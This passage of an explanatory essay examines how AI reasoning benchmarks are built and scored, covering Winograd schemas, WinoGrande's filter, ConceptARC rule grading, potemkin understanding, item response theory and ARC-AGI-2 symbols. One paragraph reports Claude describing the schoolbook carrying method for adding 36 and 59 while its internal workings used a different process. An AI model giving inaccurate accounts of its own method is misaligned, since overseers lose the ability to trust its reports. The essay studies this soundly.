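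The control with the parties deleted isolates word association less reliably, because someone choosing between "trophy" and "suitcase" can guess which was supposed to fit into the other, rebuild the sentence and reason as usual. Part of the 40.4% may therefore come from reasoning. Memorization may also have contributed, since RoBERTa got the trophy pair right in both controls, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that it had memorized this much-quoted example. In any case, leaving out the associative sentences hardly changed the score on full sentences, so those sentences explain little of RoBERTa's success.

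Elazar and colleagues also tested models without training them on WinoGrande. They replaced the pronoun with the noun it refers to, hid the special word, and had each model choose between the two special words. For example, a model had to complete "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because the trophy is too ___" with "large" or "small". All six models scored below 25% on WinoGrande pairs, and the best reached 20.8%.

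The researchers call this random performance, but guessing would have done better. On the Winograd collection, BERT-base, one of the smaller models, scored 56.5% on items but only 15.2% on pairs. It therefore chose the same special word for both parties in about 83% of pairs, whereas a guesser would do so in 50%. Its item score alone would have suggested a slight ability to resolve the sentences. The best model on that collection, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 57.6% of pairs right, far more than guessing would. The conclusion that every model performed randomly depends on trusting WinoGrande and discounting the older collection because it contains clues.

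The same method works for larger groups. Elazar and colleagues give each group the score of its worst-answered member, so a tester can add versions with the names swapped, the tense changed or a synonym substituted, and require correct answers to all of them. With four two-choice questions per group, a guesser passes one group in sixteen on average. However, one faulty item invalidates the whole group's score. If 2% of items are faulty, about 15% of groups of eight will contain at least one.

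A system can also pass pair scoring by finding a separate clue in each special word, as when "carcinogenic" points to the pills and "pregnant" to the women. A tester should therefore run the damaged sentences through a strong model before the test and rewrite any pair the model repeatedly gets right.

### Scoring the reason as well as the answer

Another safeguard is to ask for a reason and give credit only if both the answer and the reason are right. Suppose a system says that "it" is the trophy because trophies are usually large. The answer is correct, but the same reason would lead to the wrong answer if the special word were "small". Elazar and colleagues mention a dataset, WinoWhy, in which a model has to distinguish plausible reasons for the correct answer from erroneous ones. A computer can grade these choices, but the model is given the right reason among the options. If systems write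 their own reasons, somebody has to judge whether those reasons are right.

The most detailed trial of this approach is *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which uses puzzles in the format of Chollet's ARC to test each concept in many settings. It covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task, for a total of 480 grids. A solver who has only a trick for one arrangement of shapes should fail when the same concept appears in another. In 2023, people did far better on these puzzles than any program.

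By 2025 the difference in plain accuracy had gone. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, report that OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid for 75.6% of the puzzles when it could also run Python code, against 73% for people. The team, which includes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, had also asked for the rule behind each answer. They sorted the rules into three classes:

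- *intended*, if the rule used the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind
- *unintended*, if it fitted the worked examples but missed that concept
- *incorrect*, if it did not even fit the examples

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the digit that encoded each colour (an arbitrary label), and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the digits that occurred least often and took the second smallest. That happened to give the right grid, so ordinary scoring would have counted it as correct.

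About 27% of o3's correct grids, 28% of Gemini's and 19% of Claude's were based on unintended or incorrect rules, compared with about 7% of people's. Requiring an intended rule as well as a correct grid lowers o3's score from 75.6% to about 55%. The human score falls from 73% to between 54% and 68%, a range that reflects the 19% of people's rules for correct grids that the researchers could not classify. People probably still lead on this stricter score. However, they saw coloured pictures while the models read digits, and nobody has tested whether people reading digits would take similar shortcuts.

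Judging rules is laborious and requires some interpretation. When four members of the team independently classified 192 rules, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. Across three runs on 48 of the test grids, each model's totals stayed stable, but its rule fell into the same class all three times on only about 55% of the grids. A tester can therefore use this method to estimate how often a model relies on shortcuts, but one run is weak evidence of how it solves any particular puzzle.

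It is also unclear whether a model uses the rule it states. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the model's own grid in more than 90% of cases, including many where the grid was wrong. This is decent evidence that the model uses the rule, but it could have made up a plausible rule to fit its answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses a clear example of a model misdescribing its method. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Anthropic's Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Researchers who examined its internal workings found that it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

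Scoring reasons can also show that a model is better at abstraction than its answers suggest. When the puzzles came as images, o3 produced the right grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. It often made visual errors, misjudging the size of the grid or the position of a shape.

Group scoring would catch some of the shortcuts without anyone reading the rules. In one ConceptARC task only two outputs were plausible, so a rule that ignored the concept was right about half the time. If the tester required all three test grids to be right, such a rule would pass by luck only about one time in eight. But group scoring would miss other shortcuts. In a task about stacked shapes, Claude took the least densely filled colour to be the shape at the bottom, which would also have worked on the task's other test grids. To expose this shortcut, a tester would have to write a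 new task in which the bottom shape was dense.

Beger and colleagues also tried a simpler check on a newer model, GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&", leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Over two runs, accuracy on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. The researchers think that training on ARC material had overfitted the model to the digits. Some of the fall may instead be because strings of punctuation are harder for a language model to read, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

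### Defining a concept and using it

A system that states a principle correctly may be unable to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o. The model correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed such a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When the researchers asked whether those two words rhyme, the model correctly said no.

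Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant example or statement as valid or invalid, and write f* for the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that any person who agrees with f* on all of them agrees with it everywhere. If a model can agree with f* on a keystone and still depart from it elsewhere, the keystone is not a valid test for that model. They call this false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Potemkin is said to have built.

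"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they then had to classify examples, write new ones under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is scaled so that 1 means guessing, so the models misclassified about 27% of the examples.

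A LessWrong forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorize definitions they can't use, and that the study has no human baseline. Both points are fair. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this with examples, not a measured human error rate. The post also accuses them of inflating the numbers by doubling them, and it halves all three rates to correct for this. But according to the paper, only the classification rate was on the doubled scale, so the failure rates for writing and editing really were about 40%.

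The researchers partly answered the objection about definitions. In a further analysis, they credited a model with a concept only if it had also classified several examples correctly. Models that met this stricter standard were only modestly more likely to get ten further examples right.

Their other test needs no answer key. A model writes an example or a non-example of a concept, and later has to say which it is. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. This is an easy way to find unstable concepts, but a model that consistently misunderstands a concept would also get a perfect 0.

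Queloz and Beckmann dispute the term "Potemkin". They argue that a language model contains many mechanisms running in parallel, and that a sound one may be present but outweighed by others. They cite an experiment on balancing brackets in which researchers strengthened a model's reliable mechanisms and raised its accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. So when a model defines a rule but fails to apply it, the failure doesn't prove that the model lacks a sound mechanism for that rule.

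Researchers disagree about how permanent the problem is. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the gap between explaining and doing to the architecture of language models. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examined a similar gap between recognizing what a character knows and using that knowledge. The gap varied in size between models and tasks, and interventions could partly close it, which suggests that architecture is at most part of the cause.

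Testers can largely set this dispute aside when they design the scoring. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, recommend tests that separate explaining a familiar category from applying it to a new set. They contrast a student who can say what a verb is with a linguist who works out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language. In a test of reference, a correct account of how pronouns work should earn no marks unless the system also resolves the pronouns in the pairs.

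### How much information an item gives

Even with sound scoring, some items do little to separate one system from another. Educational testers describe this with *item response theory*, which models the chance of a correct answer to each item. In its two-parameter form,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here P is the probability that a test-taker answers the item correctly, and θ is the test-taker's ability. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which P is one half. Its *discrimination*, a, is how steeply P rises as ability passes b.

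On an item with discrimination a = 1, a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty b has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. But for a test-taker who already has a 99% chance, an extra unit of ability raises it only to 99.6%. A tester would need a very large number of items this easy to notice the difference.

The *information* that an item gives about θ is a²P(1 − P), which equals 0.25a² when P is 0.5 and 0.0099a² when P is 0.99. A tester would therefore need about 25 items that the system passes 99% of the time to match one that it passes half the time. So a test becomes worse at distinguishing between systems as their scores approach the ceiling, even if nobody has tuned for it.

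The formula assumes that a very weak test-taker almost never succeeds, but a guesser gets half of all two-choice Winograd questions right. Allowing for guessing cuts the information from a two-choice item of difficulty b to a third of the figure above when θ = b. The theory also assumes that, at a given ability, success on one item doesn't affect the chance of success on another. This is doubtful for the two nearly identical sentences in a Winograd schema, so it is safer to treat each pair as one item. Estimating a and b also takes many test-takers, and items that are hard for people may be easy for models.

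In practice, only a small share of a benchmark's items may be useful. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of the same small coding agent on 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks in every run and 83 in none, so a slight improvement was likely to show only on the other 35.

### Sampling error

A score also depends on which items happen to be in the test. If a system's true rate of correct answers is p and the test has n independent items, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a system that scores 90% on the 273 sentences of the standard Winograd collection, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/273), or about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 86% to 94%. The system's true rate could therefore be above or below the 92% that Bender's online workers averaged.

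Pair scores are less precise because there are half as many pairs as sentences. The standard error is 3.4 points for a score of 80% on 136 pairs, and about 4 points for the control tests by Elazar and colleagues. RoBERTa scored 33.9% on the part with the pronoun, which is suggestive at a little over two standard errors above guessing. With the parties deleted, it scored 40.4%, nearly four standard errors above guessing.

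Rerunning a system on the same items measures the chance variation between runs, which is often smaller than the error from the choice of items. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the coding agent succeeded on about 20% of its attempts. With four attempts per task, chance variation between repeats had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Based on the published figures, a new sample of 128 similar tasks would shift the score by about three points. Neither figure includes the inflation that occurs when a developer submits many versions and reports the best.

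A tester would need 900 independent sentences to bring the standard error at a score of 90% down to one percentage point. That would mean 450 schemas, even if the two sentences in each counted as independent. Levesque and colleagues expected that writing about 100 schemas would take one or two weeks, so writing 450 would take one to two months.

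## How language models came to pass the Winograd test

The makers of the Winograd Schema Challenge excluded questions that could be answered from obvious word associations, tested their questions on people and kept the contest questions secret. But within nine years of Levesque's proposal, a program scored over 90% on the standard collection. All scores in this section are percentages of individual questions answered correctly.

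### The 2016 contest

The only formal contest took place in July 2016. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz describe its two rounds in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*. The first had 60 pronoun disambiguation problems. Systems that did well enough would go on to a second round of Winograd schemas, with one sentence chosen at random from each pair. A system that reached the pass mark in both rounds could win $25,000 from the software company Nuance Communications.

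Four teams entered six systems, and none reached the second round. Scores ranged from 32% to 58%. Random guessing would have scored 44%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*. Two systems by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China got the top score of 58%, or 35 correct answers, but only after the organizers corrected unexpected punctuation in the input files. Before that, the best score was 48%.

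Most of the other entrants had prepared for the published examples. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, report that these systems contained only the specific knowledge that those examples required, and did no better than chance on new ones. Because the contest questions were hidden, this preparation did not help them. The organizers planned another contest for 2018, but it never took place, and the sponsor withdrew. Researchers went on measuring progress with 273 sentences that every developer could read.

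### From 64% to 90%

The first big gains came from language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how probable each word is after the words before it. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and compared how probable the rest of the sentence became. For the trophy sentence, they calculated

P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy)

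and the same probability with "the suitcase" as the last words before the gap. The higher probability decided the answer. They generally got better results when they left out the probability of the candidate itself, which the model estimates before it reaches a special word at the end of the sentence.

One model scored 56.4% and ten models together scored 61.5%. Trinh and Le then searched a huge collection of web pages for documents whose short word sequences overlapped most with those in the test questions. They trained four more models on the top 0.1%, nearly a million documents, many of them stories. One of these models scored 62.6% alone, and all fourteen together scored 63.7%. The researchers used only the questions, not the answers, to select the documents, but this was still a form of tuning because they chose training text to suit one test.

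The next step was *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished language model a little further on examples of one task. Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, fine-tuned BERT on the pronoun problems that Rahman and Ng's students had written, after removing the six that closely matched test sentences. For each problem they minimized

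L = −log P(correct) + α · max(0, log P(wrong) − log P(correct) + β).

The first term rewards the model for giving the correct candidate a high probability. The second adds a penalty unless the correct candidate beats the wrong one by a margin β. With α = 20 and β = 0.2, the penalty was heavy, but it applied only when the correct candidate was less than about 1.2 times as probable as the wrong one.

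Training on the students' problems raised BERT's score from 61.9% to 71.4%. The team also took 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia in which a noun occurred twice, hid the second occurrence and trained BERT to restore it. Training on these sentences alone gave no improvement, but training on them before the students' problems brought the score to 72.5%. The pairing of the problems seemed to matter too. When trained on half of the students' problems, BERT scored 70.3% if the half consisted of complete pairs and 66.3% if it contained one sentence from each pair.

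In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the newer RoBERTa on the students' problems and got 83.1%. Fine-tuning it on their own, much larger set of problems instead raised the score to 90.1%. People had averaged 92% in Bender's study, and the majority answer of three crowd workers was right 96.5% of the time.

| System | Training on pronoun problems | Score on the 273 sentences |
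|---|---|---|
| Fourteen language models (2018) | None, but some text chosen to resemble the questions | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 (2019) | None | 70.7% |
| BERT (2019) | Students' problems and Wikipedia sentences | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa (2019) | Students' problems | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa (2019) | WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | None | 88.3% |

Much of the rise in scores came from better general models. When both were trained on the students' problems, RoBERTa scored about 12 points higher than BERT. Training RoBERTa on WinoGrande instead raised its score by another seven points.

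### WinoGrande and its filter

Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande because they doubted that the high scores reflected common sense. They paid crowd workers 40 cents for each pair of sentences. To prevent repetition, the researchers required each worker to use a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. Three other workers then checked every question. The researchers kept a question if most of these workers answered it correctly, they found one answer clearly more plausible, and they could not guess the answer from the words near the pronoun alone. About 53,000 of 77,000 questions passed.

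These checks could remove an obvious clue from one question but could not detect habits that ran through the whole collection. For that purpose the researchers wrote AfLite, an algorithm that removes questions that simple classifiers can solve. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then discard those questions.
2. Use this model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*.
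3. Train 64 linear classifiers to predict the answers from the embeddings, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions. A linear classifier only adds up the numbers with fixed weights, so it cannot do any elaborate reasoning.
4. Have each classifier answer the questions outside its sample, and give every question a score equal to the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, provided that they score at least 75%.
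6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 500 questions qualify for removal or no more than 10,000 remain.

In one pair that AfLite flagged, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks "because he found them [exciting/dull]". A program can match the pleasant word "exciting" to the thing the monkey loves and the unpleasant word "dull" to the thing he ignores. In a pair that survived, Robert got up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had [less/more] time before school. The sentence doesn't describe either of them in pleasant or unpleasant terms that a program could match.

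The filter left 12,282 questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues set aside 1,767 of them for the test set and 1,267 for the development (or validation) set. The other 9,248 went into the training set, along with about 31,000 that the filter had removed. The three sets together contained nearly 44,000 questions.

At launch, the majority answer of three people was right on 94.0% of the test questions, while RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on all the available material. RoBERTa scored 50.0% when it saw only the part of the sentence around the blank that replaced the pronoun, so the nearby words did little to reveal the answer. When trained on the students' problems, RoBERTa scored 83.1% on the Winograd sentences but only 58.9% on this test. That comparison exaggerates the difference in difficulty, since the researchers had used RoBERTa to choose the new test's questions.

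RoBERTa's score also depended heavily on its training questions. It did no better than chance after training on only the 9,248 filtered questions, but scored 74.7% after training on about 10,000 from the unfiltered set. It evidently needed the easier questions, which may have taught it how to do the task, or taught it clues that the filter had failed to remove from the test.

The filter also damaged the pairs, because it could remove one sentence and keep the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the questions left after filtering have no partner, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56% in their 2022 review. A tester cannot calculate pair scores for those questions. The review also found faulty questions that the filter had missed. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the test-taker must choose which of the two "were square", although the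 sentence already states the answer.

WinoGrande was a hard test for about two years. By 2021 a system called UNICORN, which its developers had trained on WinoGrande and several other common-sense tests, scored about 91%. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 with only a few examples in its prompt. Gevers and other researchers at the University of Antwerp later reviewed the 1,267 validation questions and rejected 82 as defective. A system that guessed on those and answered the rest correctly would score about 97%. That is only about six points above UNICORN's score, so WinoGrande is now of little use for ranking strong models.

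### Four explanations for the high scores

Contamination is the simplest explanation, because the Winograd sentences had been online for years. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, searched BERT's training text for sentences resembling the test questions. BERT scored 79.2% on the 53 questions with a match and 69.5% on the other 220, a gap of about one and a half standard errors, which could be due to chance. The advantage disappeared for the closest matches, nearly all of which were exact copies. A copy of "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy" does not reveal who was heavy, whereas a similar sentence about Tom being unable to lift Melissa does, because "she" can only be Melissa.

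WNLI, a version of the test with true-or-false questions, gives better evidence because its 145 test questions came from unpublished schemas, although its training questions overlap heavily with the 273 published sentences. RoBERTa scored 89% on the test questions in 2019, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 65%. Leaked test questions therefore cannot explain most of its success. Leaks are a bigger concern for later models, since RedPajama, a widely used collection of training text, contains 58% of the Winograd sentences.

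A less direct form of contamination may have mattered more. RoBERTa's developers included Trinh and Le's collection of stories in its training text. Whether or not they had the test in mind, they trained RoBERTa on many documents that researchers had picked for their resemblance to the Winograd questions. Nobody has published a comparison that isolates how much this helped.

Word association explains the early scores better than the later ones. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) classed 37 of the 273 sentences as "associative", meaning that word association suggests the answer. Trinh and Le's fourteen models got 83.8% of these right but only 60.6% of the rest. The researchers also swapped the candidates in 131 sentences where this left the meaning clear, such as Emma and Janie in a sentence about passing a ball. The models' score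 on those sentences fell from 63.4% to 53.4%. But a system that got every associative sentence right and guessed the rest would score only 57% overall. A system that scores 90% must be using more than these associations, though it may be relying on subtler clues that human readers don't notice.

Fine-tuning on similar problems clearly helped too, since BERT gained nearly ten points from training on the students' problems. Some of what a model learns this way is just the form of the question, which doesn't help it on other tasks. But GPT-3 scored 88.3% with no fine-tuning on pronoun problems, so such training was not essential for large enough models.

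The remaining explanation is that the models really had learned more about the world or about language. Trinh and Le argued for this even when their models scored 63.7%. They found that the special word was among the two words that contributed most to the models' choices in 97 of 133 cases, and took this as a sign of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". It does show that the models were often using the right word, but a model that relied on association would use it too. Trichelair and colleagues were more sceptical but attributed a small part of the gains to genuine progress.

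Sakaguchi and colleagues offered stronger evidence from a different test, COPA, in which a system picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Training RoBERTa on WinoGrande before COPA raised its COPA score from 86.4% to 90.6%. Practice with pronouns alone would not obviously help with COPA. But the researchers warned that shortcuts in the older tests might explain some of the improvement.

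### The verdict of the test's makers

Vid Kocijan, who had led the work on fine-tuning BERT, wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Thomas Lukasiewicz, Gary Marcus and two of the test's creators, Davis and Morgenstern. The paper concluded that the test had met two of its three goals. People found it easy and computers could grade it, but it was not an adequate test of common-sense reasoning.

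The paper's main explanation is that the designers assumed a machine would have to do the task the way people do, the same error Chollet described in the case of chess. A model could instead learn enough patterns of language to choose the right noun and still be unable to use facts about containers to pack a box. The paper also says that fine-tuning may make knowledge available for one task only, and that the collection covered a small part of common sense. For example, only one schema required reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs.

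They doubt that any large set of short questions of one type can test common sense, because developers can always collect similar questions and train on them. They suggest longer tasks, such as reading a document and answering questions freely, and accept that these are harder to grade.

This verdict is convincing on whether success with pronouns shows common sense in general. It is a weaker objection to the test as a measure of whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, since the review agrees that large language models "do very well at pronoun disambiguation". The review also concedes that the critique by Elazar and colleagues, which it relies on, examined fine-tuned systems and doesn't cover the later successes of models like GPT-3. Its statement that there was little evidence of consistent common sense concerned the models of 2022, not the much stronger ones that followed.

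### Rewording the sentences

A model that understands a sentence should still find the referent after someone rewords it. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *WinoWhat* using WinoGrande's validation questions. They had five language models rewrite each sentence so that the blank came at the end, chose the best version of each and corrected 433 of these by hand. They then tested ten open models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT families on both the original and reworded questions. They also reworded samples of 100 Winograd sentences and 100 questions from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are not public.

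| Questions | Average score of the ten models, original wording | Average score, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande validation set | 69% | 59% |
| WinoGrande test sample | 68% | 59% |
| Winograd sample | 82% | 58% |

All ten models did worse on the reworded validation questions. The best, Llama 2 70B, fell from 78% to 70% on those questions and from 88% to 66% on the Winograd sample.

Rewording may not be the only cause, because the scoring method also changed. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues measured the probability of the words after the blank, as Trinh and Le had done. When the blank came at the end, there were no such words, so they measured the probability of the candidate itself. Such a change can affect scores. In the study by Trichelair and colleagues, the same version of GPT-2 scored 69.2% on the Winograd sentences when the calculation left out the candidate's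 own probability and 64.5% when it included it.

However, the change of method applied to all three sets, and the Winograd sentences lost about 14 points more than the others. Models had scored much higher on them than on WinoGrande questions in the original wording, but not after rewording. Memorization would produce this pattern, although Winograd sentences might also be harder to reword naturally. Memorization does not explain the smaller drop on WinoGrande. The researchers found none of WinoGrande's validation questions in the training text of another model, Pythia 12B, but its score still fell from 63% to 52%.

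The models in this study date from 2022 to 2024, so the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026. Anyone who repeats the experiment should use one scoring method throughout, which is easy if the models state their answers.

Translation is another way to replace the wording, and *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) compares model performance on human and machine translations. Translated items need checking as carefully as new ones. When the Winograd sentences were translated into Portuguese, the translators had to change some because the grammatical gender of the nouns gave away the answer, and they dropped eight.

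### Warnings that came early

Kocijan and colleagues record in their review that several researchers foresaw the outcome. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this narrow task without solving the problem of understanding. That April, the language researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he fine-tuned BERT. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others proposed requiring systems to explain their answers. The organizers rejected this because they had no clear way to grade explanations, and they now think their decision may have helped systems pass the test sooner.

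There were also signs, well before any system reached 90%, that scores on the published sentences might be unreliable. In 2015 one team reported 69% on a selection of the Winograd sentences, but other researchers later found that its system performed at chance on a different selection. At the 2016 contest, entrants who had prepared for the published examples failed on new ones. Testers could have responded to either result by keeping a hidden set in regular use.

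In June 2018, Trinh and Le showed that training on text chosen to resemble the questions could raise a single model's score by about six points. By November, Trichelair and colleagues had shown that swapping the candidate answers within the questions could remove most of a system's lead over guessing. The best score on the whole collection was still about 64%. In May 2019, BERT's score rose substantially after training on only about 1,300 similar problems. Six months later, RoBERTa scored above 90%.

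## Giving words and symbols a new meaning inside the test

The Winograd sentences became less useful partly because models could prepare for them, either by training on the sentences themselves or by learning the everyday associations behind them. A tester can make such preparation less helpful by giving a word or symbol a new meaning inside the test. The usual meaning then leads to the wrong answer, so the test-taker has to use the one it has just been given.

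### A word with an old and a new meaning

In an invented example, the staff of a warehouse call its cellar "the attic". Priya, who works there, tells a colleague, "I left the ladder in the attic." Her father, who doesn't know about this custom, phones her from his house and says, "I left the suitcase in the attic." The test-taker has to say whether each object is at the top or the bottom of its building. The ladder is at the bottom and the suitcase is at the top.

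A system that ignores the definition puts both objects at the top, and one that applies the definition everywhere puts both at the bottom. Each gets one of the two questions right, so its item score is 50% and its pair score is 0%. The pair score is therefore as useful here as it is for Winograd schemas.

If a system gets the ladder's location wrong, it may have missed the definition, or understood it and then fallen back on the usual meaning. The tester can tell which by asking what the staff call the cellar. The tester can also write a second version that replaces "the attic" with a made-up word, such as "the dorn". If the system locates the ladder correctly in the second version but not in the first, the usual meaning of "attic" is probably interfering.

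Developers can prepare for this format too. A program can produce thousands of redefinitions, and a model that practises on them may learn to apply any definition it sees. The suitcase question detects that habit, but only until developers add similar questions to their practice material. The tester should vary the clue that determines which meaning applies. In the warehouse example the clue is the speaker, but it could also be the place, the date or a later sentence that cancels the definition.

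### Early tests with altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks instead of the meanings of words. They gave language models eleven tasks, each in a default and an altered version. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base ten and in other bases. The same digits stand for different numbers in different bases, so 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and a chess opening in which knights and bishops had swapped places.

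Wu and colleagues also used simpler questions to check whether the models had understood each altered rule. For base nine, a model had to know which number follows another, such as 20 after 18. A model that passes this check but gets the sums wrong understands the rule but can't use it reliably. The models generally did better than guessing on the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the default ones.

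The researchers concluded that the models relied partly on procedures tied to the familiar versions. That is plausible, but a drop in accuracy doesn't prove it, because most people would also make more mistakes in base nine, which they have practiced less. To interpret the size of a drop, a tester would need to know how much worse people do on the same altered tasks when they have plenty of time.

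The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, produced a purer test of redefinition called "Redefine". One item redefined π as 462 and required the model to give its first digit. The right answer is 4, but a model that uses the usual value answers 3. Larger models tended to make this mistake more often, perhaps because they had learned the usual value more firmly. The task is so simple that lack of skill is unlikely to explain the errors.

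Both results are about models from 2023 or earlier and are a poor guide to the models of 2026. There is some evidence that habit still mattered in a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, which solved fewer ARC puzzles when punctuation marks replaced the usual digits (see the section on scoring). But that test changed only the notation, not the rules. ARC-AGI-2 goes further, because its puzzles often give symbols a meaning that the solver has to discover.

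### How ARC-AGI-2 defines its symbols

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same format as the original ARC (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). A task usually has two to five demonstrations, each an input grid and its output grid. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells in up to ten colours. The test-taker then sees one or more new input grids and has two attempts to produce the whole output for each. There are no instructions, so the test-taker has to learn from the demonstrations what the colours and shapes mean.

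In the simplest puzzles, a colour means the same thing in every grid of the task. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ARC-AGI-1 in which every red cell gains yellow neighbours at its corners and every blue cell gains orange neighbours along its sides. A solver can learn these two rules once and apply them throughout the task.

Many ARC-AGI-2 tasks require more. They contain what Chollet and colleagues call symbols, which are objects that stand for something other than themselves, and the task itself defines what they stand for. Their standard example is public task e3721c99. Its input grid contains grey shapes and a legend of coloured rectangles with holes in them. To solve it, a test-taker has to:

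1. Recognize that the coloured rectangles are a key to the puzzle and not shapes to change.
2. Count the holes in each rectangle. Suppose that a blue rectangle has one hole and a red one has two.
3. Count the holes in each grey shape.
4. Give each grey shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes, so that a shape with two holes becomes red.
5. Remove any grey shape whose number of holes matches no rectangle.

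When ARC Prize (2025) launched the test, no leading reasoning system had solved this task. The systems checked for symmetries, tried mirroring and other transformations, and identified which elements were connected. But they did not treat the rectangles as standing for anything.

The foundation calls another type of task *contextual rule application*. In public task b5ca7ac4, the solver has to stack shapes on the left or right side of the grid, depending on a cue such as the colour of each shape's outline. The outline works much like the special word in a Winograd schema, since changing it sends an otherwise identical shape to the other side. ARC Prize found that systems tended to focus on superficial patterns and miss the principle that decided which rule applied.

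Some ARC-AGI-2 tasks are difficult for reasons that have little to do with interpreting symbols. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize several objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. In another, the solver must place objects one at a time, and each object's position depends on the previous one. The total score therefore reflects several other skills as well as interpreting symbols.

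### Understanding a symbol and counting its holes

Even failure on e3721c99 may have little to do with symbols. In *Building an ARC-2 Solver*, Ray describes giving several models the correct rule for this puzzle and asking them only to apply it. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still got almost every object wrong when it received the grids as text, succeeding only on a few objects with no holes. It did even worse with images alone and could not reproduce the basic layout of the grid.

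The model did better when it received both the text and an image. Larger cells, gridlines and coordinates helped further. Ray then asked it to draw the answer only after describing what it saw and planned to do, which brought the output to 92.4% similarity with the correct grid. This still counts as a failure on ARC-AGI-2, which requires an exact match. The descriptions showed that the model merged separate shapes and miscounted holes.

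This was an informal experiment on one puzzle, with models that are now old, but it shows that a model can fail a test of symbols without misunderstanding any symbol. That makes the foundation's diagnosis of this example less certain. The systems at launch may have had both problems, because their attempts at mirroring suggest that they had not found the rule either. A tester can separate the two problems by rerunning each puzzle with the rule supplied. If a system still fails, it is at least partly because it has trouble perceiving the grid or carrying out the rule.

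Legends remained difficult for some later systems. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) lists a public task, 88e364bc, that no method in the study solved. Its legend encodes directions of movement, and the solver has to simulate that movement in several areas while respecting borders and colours. Here too, a solver could also fail at steps other than reading the legend.

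### Demonstrations that leave only one meaning

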